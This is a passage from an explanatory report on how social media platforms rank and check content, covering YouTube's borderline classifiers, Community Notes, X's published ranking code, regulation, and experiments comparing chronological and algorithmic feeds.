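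A third complaint is that a company used to check something and stopped. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) gives the example of Twitter's blue checkmark, which once marked accounts that the company had confirmed as authentic and notable, and now comes with a paid subscription. The ranking code published in 2023, after payment had replaced the check, still multiplied the scores of badge-holders' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for those who didn't. The code X released in 2025 no longer applies those multipliers, but the badge remains an input to the ranking model, and outsiders can't see what effect it has.

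Ranking formulas sometimes include more than predicted reactions. Most platforms give quality metrics substantial weight, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Google pays people to rate search results. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has used measures of how much traffic a website receives from elsewhere on the internet and how central the site is in the web's network of links. Facebook's two measures are evidence about the publisher, so a mistaken article in a respected newspaper scores better on them than an accurate post on a biologist's little-known website.

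### How YouTube's raters train its classifiers

In 2011 YouTube began using classifiers to limit recommendations of racy and violent videos, and in 2015 it added sensational tabloid material. In January 2019 it announced that it would reduce recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules (YouTube, 2019). These include conspiracy theories and claims such as that orange juice can cure cancer. The company expected the change to affect less than one per cent of its videos. It left the borderline videos on the site, where people could still find them by searching and channel subscribers might still see them recommended.

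The process, as YouTube described it in 2021, starts with people. Evaluators in many countries watch videos and assess them under published guidelines, with help from experts such as doctors on medical subjects. To decide how "authoritative" a video is, they consider:

- whether it delivers what it promises
- what expertise its aim requires
- the reputation of the speaker and the channel
- its main topic
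- whether it is satire

Evaluators consider whether a YouTube video is inaccurate or misleading, whether it is intolerant, and whether it could do harm. YouTube combines their answers into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline or to contain harmful misinformation.

YouTube then trains a model to reproduce the evaluators' judgments and applies it to every video on the site. It promotes news and information videos more when they score higher for authoritativeness. It demotes any video the model classifies as borderline, whatever the video's watch time and survey scores.

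Only the human evaluators, and the experts who advise them, can compare a claim with evidence. The model estimates what they would have said. That should work well for familiar claims, such as that the moon landings were faked, but less well for a new rumour unlike anything in the rated sample. Reputation helps with new claims, but it is a poor guide when a respected surgeon is wrong about vaccines. The borderline score also reflects things other than accuracy, so a false but harmless video about Atlantis might score lower than an accurate one that is cruel about a minority.

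### Fact-checks, and what Meta ended

A fact-checker works on one claim at a time. To check the claim about the mayor, a fact-checker might ring the town hall and read the court records. In Meta's programme on Facebook and Instagram, independent organisations investigated and rated posts. If they rated a post "false", Meta labelled it and lowered its position in the feed. Fact-checking fits the definition of verification better than the other checks in this section, because the evidence comes from outside the platform and bears on the claim itself.

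On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end this programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. The change removed the demotion as well as the labels, because a note adds context to a Meta post without reducing its distribution. Meta kept its fact-checking partners in other countries at that point. It also continued to check content in other ways, and Instagram's feed still had its "integrity processes" in June 2026.

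Other companies were introducing notes at about the same time. Adobe (2025) reported in April that notes were live across Meta's apps and that TikTok was adding a similar feature called Footnotes.

### Notes chosen by people who disagree

Meta borrowed the idea from X, which calls the feature Community Notes and originally called it Birdwatch. A volunteer writes a short correction or explanation, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate it, and an algorithm determines whether it appears under the post.

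A simple vote would reward whichever side had more volunteers, so X's algorithm looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. It does this with the technique that television recommenders use to learn tastes. In simplified form, the predicted rating by volunteer u of note n is

rating = μ + a_u + b_n + x_u · y_n

where μ is the average rating, a_u is how generous this volunteer is, and x_u and y_n place the volunteer and the note on the main line of disagreement. The remaining number, b_n, is how helpful people find the note after allowing for whose side it favours. X selects notes mainly by b_n. A recommender would use the last term to give people what suits them. Here, its purpose is to strip that effect out.

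Two invented notes under the post about the mayor show the difference. Volunteers on one side have x = 1 and those on the other have x = −1. The average μ is 0.2, and everyone is equally generous, so a_u is 0.

| | Note citing court records | Note calling the post a typical smear |
|---|---|---|
| b (helpfulness after allowing for sides) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| y (whose side it favours) | 0.05 | 0.40 |
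| Rating by the mayor's supporters (x = 1) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Rating by the mayor's opponents (x = −1) | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Plain average if 90 per cent are supporters | 0.74 | 0.77 |

X's method picks the note that cites the records, whereas a plain average would pick the one about smears. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Twitter's own researchers found in 2022 that notes chosen this way scored higher on helpfulness and did more to correct false information.

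The writer of a note may have verified the claim, but the system selects which notes to show based on how people rate them. Agreement between opponents suggests that a note is true but doesn't prove it. If both sides believe that sugar makes children hyperactive, everyone may give a poor rating to a note correcting the myth. A correct note on abortion or immigration may never appear because too few people on the other side rate it well.

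Notes can still affect the feed even when they don't directly demote a post. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study in which posts with a visible note got fewer reposts and likes. A ranking model that learns from those reactions may predict fewer of them, so a note could indirectly lower a post's ranking score.

AI now writes many of the notes. Indicator, which tracks X's published figures, put the AI share of notes rated helpful at about 23 per cent in early February 2026, with peaks of 31 per cent. Among rated notes, human volunteers judged the AI-written ones helpful about as often as the others, although quality varied with the bot's design.

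### What X's models look for in a post

X's classifiers for spam, categories and policy run in a service called Grox, which X published in May 2026. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, explains that X needs Grox because the ranking model has no access to a post's content. Grox processes the text and images and transcribes the speech in videos.

In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, Aras went through the code and found that Grox's outputs include a quality score, a description, topic categories and a score for "slop", slang for low-effort material, often made with AI. *I Ran X's Open-Source Algorithm and Found 7 Variables Creators Can Control* (GoSailGlobal, 2026), a guide for people who want more reach, reports that a post needs a quality score of at least 0.4 out of 1 to pass the initial screen.

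None of the fields that Aras lists is named for accuracy. The quality score might take accuracy into account, but X withholds the prompt, the instructions that tell the language model what to assess. According to a comment in the August code, quoted in Onyx Digital's *Demoted, but not labelled* (2026), X left the prompts out "to reduce gameability of the system". The score comes from a classifier called "banger initial screen", and a banger is a hit. Bessi takes it to be a lightweight first check for potential hits. On that reading, "quality" would be closer to expected appeal than to accuracy.

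Bekavac and Mayer ran into the same obstacle in the code that X released in 2025, which uses X's chatbot model, Grok, to annotate posts. Each post can have up to 13 annotations, and four filters can remove posts that Grok has marked as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The annotations are off by default, so the code doesn't show whether they run on the live site. It also doesn't define "slop", "spam" or "low quality".

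One annotation records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, X uses this annotation only for its own statistics. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts the comment, but they could not tell whether systems outside the release use the logged counts.

They also warn against trusting a label's name. Their example is Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, which described some web addresses as blocked by a "safety blocklist". The list included the sites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

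Outsiders can't determine from the public code what X's live system does, because they can't confirm that X runs the code it published. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, also called the January 2026 version "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The later releases added a good deal. They show that X analyses posts for spam, topic, policy violations and some notion of quality, but no visible step in Grox compares a claim with evidence.

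### Too many posts, too little time

X's code weakens the most common reason for not checking content, which is that there is too much of it. If GoSailGlobal is right that Grox processes every new post, X can already run a large model on all of them. But reading a post takes much less work than verifying it. A model can usually recognise spam from the post alone, whereas verifying a claim such as "the mayor took a bribe" requires a person or program to consult other sources. The AI-written notes suggest that programs can now do part of this work, though volunteers still decide which notes appear.

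A platform also doesn't need to check every post, because a false one that 12 people will see matters less than one about to reach two million. Onyx Digital found that one of X's checks for coordinated spam already skips replies under accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, with the reason recorded in the code as "low blast radius". X could also use reach to choose which claims to verify.

Because borderline videos are rare, even an accurate classifier can make many wrong demotions. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 videos are borderline, which is close to YouTube's estimate of under one per cent. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the borderline videos and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others will catch 900 and wrongly flag 990, so more than half of the demotions would be errors. YouTube can reduce these errors by demoting only when the model is very confident, but it would then miss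 more borderline videos. The errors also help to explain why platforms prefer demotion to removal, since a wrongly demoted video can still be found.

Checks also take time, and posts spread quickly. If half of a post's remaining views arrive every six hours, a check that takes two hours can still affect 79 per cent of the views, but one that takes a day can affect only 6 per cent. Martin Saveski, who worked on the study of notes in Columbia Journalism Review, says that the sooner a note appears, the more it limits further engagement.

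Delay is a good reason not to rely on slow checks alone, but a weaker reason to let unchecked posts spread at full speed, because a platform could hold back a fast-rising post from a stranger until someone has looked at it. X takes a similar precaution for advertisers. Its code avoids placing an ad directly beside a post rated as medium risk, according to Bessi. When the system can't retrieve a quoted post's safety labels, it treats the risk as medium. X could be similarly cautious about recommending unverified health claims, although this would also delay accurate, urgent news.

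### Who decides what is true

YouTube gives a different reason for leaving borderline videos up. It says misinformation changes quickly, often lacks a clear consensus and can look different to people from different backgrounds. This is a serious point about much of politics and about the early weeks of an epidemic, when experts change their minds, but it doesn't apply to settled facts such as the shape of the Earth. The difficulty of some cases is a reason to leave those cases alone, and most of the work in a good checking system would be recognising them.

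Disagreement about what is true also matters more for removal than for ranking. A feed must put something first, and putting the most engaging claim first isn't neutral in a dispute. If platforms can't agree on the truth, they could lower the weight on predicted replies for all disputed subjects without deciding who is right.

The worry about power is harder to answer. A single "truth score" produced by a language model would let a company favour its own views while claiming to favour the truth. Bekavac and Mayer point out that language models have political and social biases, which carry over into tasks such as detecting misinformation. If the labels were undefined, nobody outside the company could check whether the model was treating some speakers unfairly. Fact-checkers publish their evidence, so readers can dispute their findings, but a quality score of 0.38 comes with no evidence to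 dispute.

### What checking costs in engagement

Companies might avoid checking content because accurate content is less engaging, and they do seem to lose some engagement in the short run when they rank on quality. Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users, including those against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active overall than users who had kept the terms.

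YouTube saw the same pattern when it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. As with YouTube's switch to watch time in 2012, a two-week launch test would have shown only the loss.

These experiments concern clickbait and tabloid material, which may annoy people whether or not it is accurate, so they don't show that demoting false content people enjoy would also bring viewers back. YouTube says that borderline videos are no more engaging than others on average, and that it loses revenue each time someone watches one because many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, it has little commercial reason to recommend these videos.

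### Pressure from governments

Politics is the most obvious explanation for Meta's decision, though it is hard to prove. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased. He announced the decision in January 2025, 13 days before Donald Trump, a long-standing critic of the company's moderation, returned to the presidency. The timing fits either a wish to please the new administration or a sincere change of mind by a man who had never much liked being a referee. Either way, the decision did not change Meta's technical ability to demote a fact-checked post.

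Governments can also require platforms to write rules about content. JOPR found that X's August 2026 code contains a hand-written filter for Brazil's elections that year, with the statute that required it quoted in a comment above. The filter removes certain posts from recommendations and has different rules for accounts the viewer follows.

American law requires much less. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A mayor falsely accused of bribery in a post can sue its author, but generally not the platform. It is less clear whether this immunity also covers the platform's decision to recommend the post. The Supreme Court did not decide the question in Gonzalez v. Google (2023). A federal appeals court held in Anderson v. TikTok (2024) that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's own recommendations.

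Immunity removes one reason to check content, but it doesn't hinder checking, because the same law also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Repealing the immunity would also do little about flat-earth videos, because most false statements are legal and nobody could sue over a claim that the earth is flat.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, as Bekavac and Mayer summarise it, requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create and take steps to reduce them. Those risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and minors, and the law lists the design of recommender systems as a factor. These services must also explain the main parameters of their ranking in plain language, offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and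 give approved researchers access to data.

None of these duties requires a platform to establish whether a post is true. A company could meet them by changing the weight on replies or slowing the spread of reposts, if it could show that this reduced the risk.

The Act also requires a platform to give users a specific statement of reasons when it restricts the visibility of their posts, and Onyx Digital notes that this includes demotion in ranking. The platform normally doesn't have to give one when a post ranks low because it is predicted to get few replies. Checking content and acting on the result therefore creates paperwork that ranking by engagement doesn't, which gives platforms a small incentive not to check.

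Social Media Today reported in August 2026 that X had started testing a tool that shows some users the labels that limit their visibility. But Onyx Digital found a path in the code by which the system can give a reply from a government account the lowest possible ranking score without applying the label, so the tool might show nothing in that case.

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its paid checkmark, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission found the checkmark deceptive because it looks like verification but requires only a subscription. The decision did not concern ranking, but on 26 January 2026 the Commission extended a separate proceeding against X to examine how the company manages the risks of its recommender system.

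## Whether unchecked ranking spreads low-quality content further

Whether a feed spreads poor content further depends on what would have filled the screen otherwise. Amplification is always measured against a baseline, and researchers use several. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, compute it for X as

A = (r_ranked / r_baseline − 1) × 100%

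where r_ranked is the share of posts of some kind in the "For You" feed and r_baseline is their share in the chronological "Following" feed. If both feeds contain the same share, A is zero.

Other baselines can give very different answers. Suppose that 6 per cent of the posts in someone's ranked feed are clickbait. With invented figures for the rest, the same feed gives three results:

| Baseline | Clickbait in the baseline | Amplification |
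|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from followed accounts | 4% | +50% |
| Random posts from the whole platform | 2% | +200% |
| Posts the person engaged with before | 8% | −25% |

Comparing the feed with posts from followed accounts shows what would change if the person switched the ranking off. If the complaint is that the feed makes people's habits worse, the comparison with past engagement matters because it shows whether the feed serves more clickbait than the person already chooses.

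A recommender that picks at random can still appear to amplify some kinds of content. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) used each user's own history as the baseline. Against this baseline, a random recommender amplified works with content warnings in a collection of fan fiction but not in a collection of films, probably because warnings were more common in the fan fiction.

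*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) uses another baseline. It compares how often X showed an author to left-leaning or right-leaning test accounts with how often it showed the same author to politically balanced ones. This measures differences in promotion between audiences, so the result would be zero if X promoted an angry commentator equally to everyone.

The chronological feed is the most common baseline, but it has its own biases. A newspaper that posts 100 times a day takes up far more of it than a friend who posts once. On X, the "For You" feed also includes posts from strangers, which the "Following" feed leaves out. Morosini and colleagues point out that they measured the whole effect of changing feeds and can't separate out the effect of ranking.

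### Low quality and high engagement

Ranking by engagement alone spreads low-quality content further only if that content tends to be more engaging. If quality and engagement were unrelated, the average quality of a feed would stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues collected the views of platform staff, many of whom had found that poor content was more engaging and described the relationship as large enough to be an important problem.

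Much of the public evidence comes from inside Facebook. In 2019 its analysts found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be rated low quality by the company's own scoring system. A year later they found that users surveyed were more likely to call posts "bad for the world" if those posts had the widest reach, especially the top 1 or 2 per cent. Mark Zuckerberg had written in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it.

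Some of the low-quality material was copied. In 2019 a substantial share of the most popular American Facebook pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans had administrators abroad, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia. Their chief tactic was to repost other people's content that had already done well. This works because a post that got many likes before will probably get them again, and the predicted number of likes doesn't depend on who made it. When Facebook published lists of its 20 most-viewed links and posts in 2021 and 2022, between 60 and 80 per cent failed basic checks for problems such as anonymous accounts, unoriginal content and spam networks.

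Research on wording supports the same conclusion, though it concerns tone more than accuracy. A 2021 meta-analysis found that each additional moral-emotional word made a message on Twitter 12 per cent more likely to be shared. Another study that year found that people shared posts about their political opponents about twice as often as posts about their own side. But outraged posts can be true or false. A post accusing a mayor of taking a bribe can use the same words whether or not the mayor took one. These findings are therefore good evidence that engagement favours anger, but weaker evidence that it favours falsehood.

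Workshop participants also found the relationship stronger for politics and health, and especially strong for shares of posts that had already passed through a long chain of reshares. In 2021 Facebook responded by removing the credit that political posts got for predicted comments and shares. In the worked example at the start, predicted replies contributed 0.60 to the score of the claim about the mayor. Without that credit, its score would fall from 0.45 to −0.15, far below the holiday photograph's.

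### The trap in measuring a sorted feed

Some of these figures exaggerate the relationship because they come from platforms that already ranked posts by engagement. A post gets more shares partly because the feed shows it to more people. Total shares reflect both a post's appeal and its exposure, so a fair comparison requires shares per view.

Counting shares per viewing leaves a second problem. Take 100 invented posts, half of them good and half poor, in which quality has nothing to do with engagement:

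| | Engaging | Dull |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 25 | 25 |
| Poor | 25 | 25 |

Suppose that half of 100 posts are good and half are poor, and that half of each group is engaging and half is dull. Quality and engagement are then uncorrelated. A feed that ranks on both will drop the 25 posts that are poor and dull. Among the 75 that people see, every poor post is engaging, compared with only half of the good ones. A researcher who studied this feed would find a correlation of −0.5 between quality and engagement. The ranking created this correlation, because a poor post could get into the feed only by being engaging.

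Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can produce the opposite mistake. Here is a set of posts in which poor quality really does go with engagement:

| | Engaging | Dull |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 40 |
| Poor | 40 | 10 |

Suppose that half of 100 posts are poor, and that 40 of the poor posts and 10 of the good ones are engaging. A chronological feed shows all 100, so it is 50 per cent poor. A feed that keeps only the engaging posts is 80 per cent poor. If a classifier then removes 36 of the 40 engaging but poor posts, 10 good posts and 4 poor ones remain, and the feed is 29 per cent poor. That is a much smaller share than in the chronological feed, even though engagement strongly favours poor posts.

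Cunningham and colleagues warn against both inferences, but say that participants felt the evidence was often enough to infer an underlying negative relationship. A platform could measure this relationship properly by showing some users a random sample of posts, including ones its models would normally rank low.

### What happens when quality terms are removed

Experiments that change the ranking itself avoid this problem. Facebook's removal of quality terms and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos both suggest that poor content holds people's attention at first. Because Facebook picked the affected users at random, their extra activity in the first month most likely came from posts that kept people scrolling and that the quality terms had been holding back. Removing the terms against clickbait and advertising pages had the biggest effect.

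Both effects later reversed. A model that could predict someone's activity two years ahead might therefore demote clickbait without a separate quality term. But ranking models mostly predict what a person will do with the post in front of them, and clickbait does well in the short term.

The published results cover how much people used the platforms but not how much more clickbait the Facebook group saw, so they support the mechanism but don't measure the amplification. If YouTube is right that borderline videos are no more engaging than others, the mechanism also wouldn't favour conspiracy theories in general.

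### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

The best-known contrary evidence comes from Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting American users to either a chronological feed or the usual ranking from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The academics worked with researchers at Meta, which supplied the data but had agreed not to censor the findings.

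The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) gives these results for Facebook. The last column multiplies the average share by the change:

| Kind of content | Average share of the feed | Change under chronological order | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
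| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |

On Instagram, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 22.1 per cent, from a share of 1.3 per cent, and uncivil content did not fall.

Removing the algorithm therefore made the content in Facebook's feed less trustworthy and more polite. People on the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook, which partly offset the rise in untrustworthy content. If the number of posts they saw fell by the same proportion, they saw about 35 per cent more untrustworthy content in total (0.8 × 1.688 = 1.35).

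These results are good evidence that chronological order doesn't reduce low-quality content in a feed. They don't show that engagement ranking does, because neither platform ranked by engagement alone. The usual Facebook feed also demoted posts that fact-checkers had rated false and used measures of publishers' quality. It resembles the 29 per cent poor feed in the second invented example, and no group in the experiment saw a feed like the 80 per cent poor one.

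A similar result from Twitter has the same limitation. The company kept some users on a chronological feed for years, and their rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8 per cent higher than that of users on the ordinary feed. But the ordinary feed's ranking also included quality measures.

The fall in uncivil posts fits the criticism of engagement ranking better. One possible explanation is that Facebook's quality terms detected unreliable publishers well but incivility less well, so uncivil posts kept more of their advantage from engagement. The experiment didn't test this.

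The algorithm also had some indirect influence on the chronological group. Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that people in this group often saw posts from people who still had the ranked feed. If a friend found a dubious article through the ranked feed and reshared it, the article would then appear in the chronological feed as an ordinary post.

In a parallel experiment, the researchers removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6 per cent, without anyone assessing individual posts. But political news fell by more than half, and participants ended up knowing less about the news. Reliable news was more common than unreliable news among the reshares, so removing them all was a very crude way to reduce unreliable content.

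### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

Facebook changed its ranking while the experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. The changes affected the group that kept the usual ranking, so the experiment partly compared chronological order with an emergency version of the algorithm.

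To estimate the effect, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of links that Facebook users viewed during the surrounding year. They classified news outlets using factual-accuracy ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 per cent lower than at other times. They concluded that the temporary changes may account for a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent advantage.

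A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes don't account for all of the difference between the feeds. In the experiment, the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower than the chronological feed's, or 0.591 times as large. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent throughout, then without them it would have been 0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78 times the chronological share, which is still 22 per cent lower. The correction could be smaller, since the experiment began almost six weeks before the drop. It could also be larger, because a surge of false claims about the election may have hidden part of the changes' effect. The two studies also defined "untrustworthy" differently.

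Little is publicly known about Meta's "break glass" measures. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes some of the 12 in a leaked memo, which Jackson helped write, from the congressional committee on the attack of 6 January 2021. One measure reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the system's confidence that it was hate speech or incitement. At 60 per cent confidence, a post's score would drop from 0.45 to 0.18. Others demoted publishers with a low score for "news ecosystem quality" and users who repeatedly posted claims that fact-checkers had rated false.

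Facebook withdrew several of these measures in late November or early December and restored them after 6 January. The drop that Bagchi and colleagues found lasted through this gap, which makes the timing hard to interpret. Some of the other 51 changes may have stayed in place, or news coverage may have changed for reasons unrelated to ranking.

Guess and colleagues stand by their results, though their paper said that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The critics agree that ranking can reduce misinformation, as the title of their paper suggests, but they disagree with Guess and colleagues about how well Facebook's everyday algorithm did so. This is difficult to settle when the company can change its ranking without telling the researchers. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms, although academics had to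 register their plans for the experiment in advance.

Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger intervention in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, a later paper from the same research partnership. Their experiment cut exposure by about 70 per cent on both platforms to sources that repeatedly published misinformation, so the amount of misinformation in a feed depends heavily on the platform's decisions. The average user saw little of this content, and a small group saw most of it. A few months of reduced exposure had no measurable effect on people's attitudes or beliefs, even among those who had seen a lot of it beforehand.

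### News outlets and activists on X

A platform with different priorities can produce the opposite result against the same baseline. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. The 4,965 American users who completed it were randomly assigned to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, collecting about 268,500 posts from each.

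| Posts from | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

After allowing for differences between users, news outlets' share of posts was 15.5 percentage points (58.1 per cent) lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Posts from activists were 27.4 per cent more common. The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological one.

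X's ranking also gave conservative posts a larger boost than liberal ones, but conservative and liberal news outlets each lost more than half of their share.

Gauthier and colleagues classified accounts by type and political leaning but did not check their claims. Since news outlets can be unreliable and activists can be accurate, the result shows that the ranking replaced professional journalism with other material, not that it spread falsehoods. Part of the fall in news outlets' share may also come from the comparison with a chronological feed, where outlets do well because they post often. A ranking that spaces out posts by the same author, as X's published code does, will reduce their share even if it doesn't penalize news.

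The experiment also found that the chronological feed is a biased baseline. People who started on the chronological feed and switched to the algorithmic one became more likely to follow conservative activists. Afterwards, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Most X users have had the algorithmic feed for years, so the accounts they follow already reflect some of its suggestions. Comparing their two feeds therefore understates how much the algorithm has changed what they see.

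Turning the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but turning it off had no detectable effect, perhaps because people who turned it off still saw the activists they had already followed. Gauthier and colleagues add that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the survey did not capture.

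Morosini and colleagues also found amplification when they looked at tone. They ran 1,120 new accounts on X for 24 days, starting with the presidential election of November 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to choose each account's likes and follows in the role of one of 14 fictional people. Toxic posts were 39.2 per cent more common in the "For You" feed, and posts that set social groups against each other were 32.3 per cent more common.

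Toxic posts rose from 3.9 to about 5.4 in every hundred. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 14 to 70 per cent for the relative increase. Toxic posts were 80.3 per cent more common for the left-leaning characters but did not change significantly for the right-leaning ones.

The difference is relevant to the theory that Democrats see more objectionable posts because they reply to them. These accounts could like posts, follow authors and open the replies, but they couldn't reply, so their own replies can't explain why they were shown toxic posts. However, a model trained on other people's behaviour might have predicted that users like them would reply.

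Test accounts can also exaggerate a platform's tendencies. Studies using accounts that blindly follow recommendations have found a push towards extreme content, but studies of real viewing have not. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) uses simulations to argue that this is because real people ignore recommendations they dislike. The accounts on X chose according to their characters' tastes, which partly addresses this problem. But the accounts were all new, and their instructions encouraged them to act on at least one post in five.

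### AI-made video on new accounts

The most widely quoted figures on mass-produced AI slop also come from new accounts. For its *AI Slop Report*, Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts it was shown. According to the technology site The Decoder, 104 of them, or 21 per cent, were AI-generated. In a similar test on TikTok, Kapwing classified 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59 per cent, as slop (Constantin, 2026, *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*).

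Kapwing sells video-editing software and benefits from the publicity, but the design of the tests is a bigger problem than the company's motives. Each figure comes from a single account. A feed adjusts to what the viewer watches, so a second account might have received a very different set of videos. The usual margin of error for 500 videos, about four percentage points either way, doesn't apply because it assumes the videos are independent. None of the first 16 Shorts in the YouTube test was AI-generated, and the proportion then climbed steadily, possibly because the feed was responding to how long each video stayed on the screen.

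An account with no history shows only what a platform recommends to new users, not what someone sees after three years of watching cookery and football. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), which also used artificial accounts, describes its results as upper limits on what the algorithm can serve and warns against treating them as estimates of what real users see.

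Kapwing's tests also have no baseline for how much of what people upload is slop, so they can't measure amplification. A TikTok feed with 59 per cent slop would have nearly tripled its share if 20 per cent of uploads were slop, but would be suppressing it if 80 per cent were. The Decoder similarly says that only Google can tell whether YouTube's algorithm is responsible.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit AI Forensics, provides a more careful count, though of search results. The researchers examined the top 30 results for each of 13 hashtags, such as #health, #history and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland. They avoided personalised feeds because someone who engages with AI videos will get more of them. Two people independently judged every item without seeing its labels or hashtags, and disagreed on about 4 per cent.

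About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated images or video. On Instagram, the share was 2 to 3 per cent in the report's country figures but 4.9 per cent in its text. Only about half of TikTok's AI items had a label. The team chose some of the hashtags because AI images on those subjects had already gone viral, so the figures may be too high for TikTok as a whole.

The same team studied both platforms using the same hashtags and much the same method, so the contrast between them is more informative than either figure alone. It shows that large amounts of AI video in search results are not inevitable, but not whether Instagram's ranking limits such videos or their makers prefer TikTok, which Stanusch and colleagues suggest may be more profitable for them.

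AI-made content isn't always deceptive. Many of the results for #trump and #zelensky were obvious satire that showed politicians as toddlers. But one TikTok video presented an AI-generated explosion as real footage from Iran. The clip's maker had first posted it on YouTube with a clear statement that it was artificial, but the statement was lost when other people copied the clip. A record of the clip's origin would have exposed the deception, which viewers' reactions could not reveal.

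Most of the AI items on TikTok came from accounts that specialise in mass-producing them. Stanusch and colleagues compare the strategy to trying every combination on a lock. If each video has a one in a thousand chance of going viral, someone who makes 100 videos has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, while someone who makes 5,000 has a 99 per cent chance. AI makes it feasible to produce 5,000 videos, and a ranking score based on predicted engagement does not factor in how many failures came before the hit.

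*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) describes how the large platforms also fund slop by paying creators, while offering their own tools for making AI video. YouTube has added Google's video generator Veo 3 to Shorts, yet its chief executive, Neal Mohan, named managing AI slop as a priority for 2026. According to The Decoder, the ten highest-earning slop channels on YouTube together make an estimated $33.6 million a year.

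Such payments can fill a feed with slop even when the ranking doesn't favour it. If AI videos grew from 5 to 50 per cent of uploads and the algorithm treated them like other videos, their share of the feed would also grow from 5 to 50 per cent. Amplification, measured against a random sample of uploads, would be zero throughout.

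## How recommendations become the data for the next recommendations

A ranking model learns from people's reactions to items that an earlier version of the model picked. The feed shows a person a few items out of millions. The person watches some and skips others, but can't react to anything the feed left out. The platform logs the reactions, and the model retrains on the log, treating it as a record of taste, then picks the next items.

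A log made this way has exposure bias because people can only engage with what the feed showed them. Someone with no football videos in their history may dislike football, or the feed may never have offered any. Even the items that did appear are hard to compare. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, note that people give more attention to whatever is near the top of a list, relevant or not. Neighbouring items also affect what people choose, according to *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025). A good video that always appears beside a cup final will get fewer clicks than it would beside something dull, even if the feed shows it just as often.

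The feedback loop can make the system's estimate of someone's taste drift while the taste stays the same. It can also change the taste itself through repeated exposure, and lead creators to change what they make to suit the ranking. Accounting better for what the feed showed can correct a wrong estimate, but it can't undo a change in taste or in what creators upload.

### From 60 per cent to 99.8

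Suppose a user likes cookery and football equally and watches half the videos of each that appear in the feed. By chance, the first 1,000 videos include 600 on cookery and 400 on football. The log then contains 300 cookery views and 200 football views, so cookery makes up 60 per cent of views. If the feed divides the next 1,000 slots in the same proportion, the user gets another 600 cookery videos. The chance imbalance persists, and as the log grows, it looks like a firm preference.

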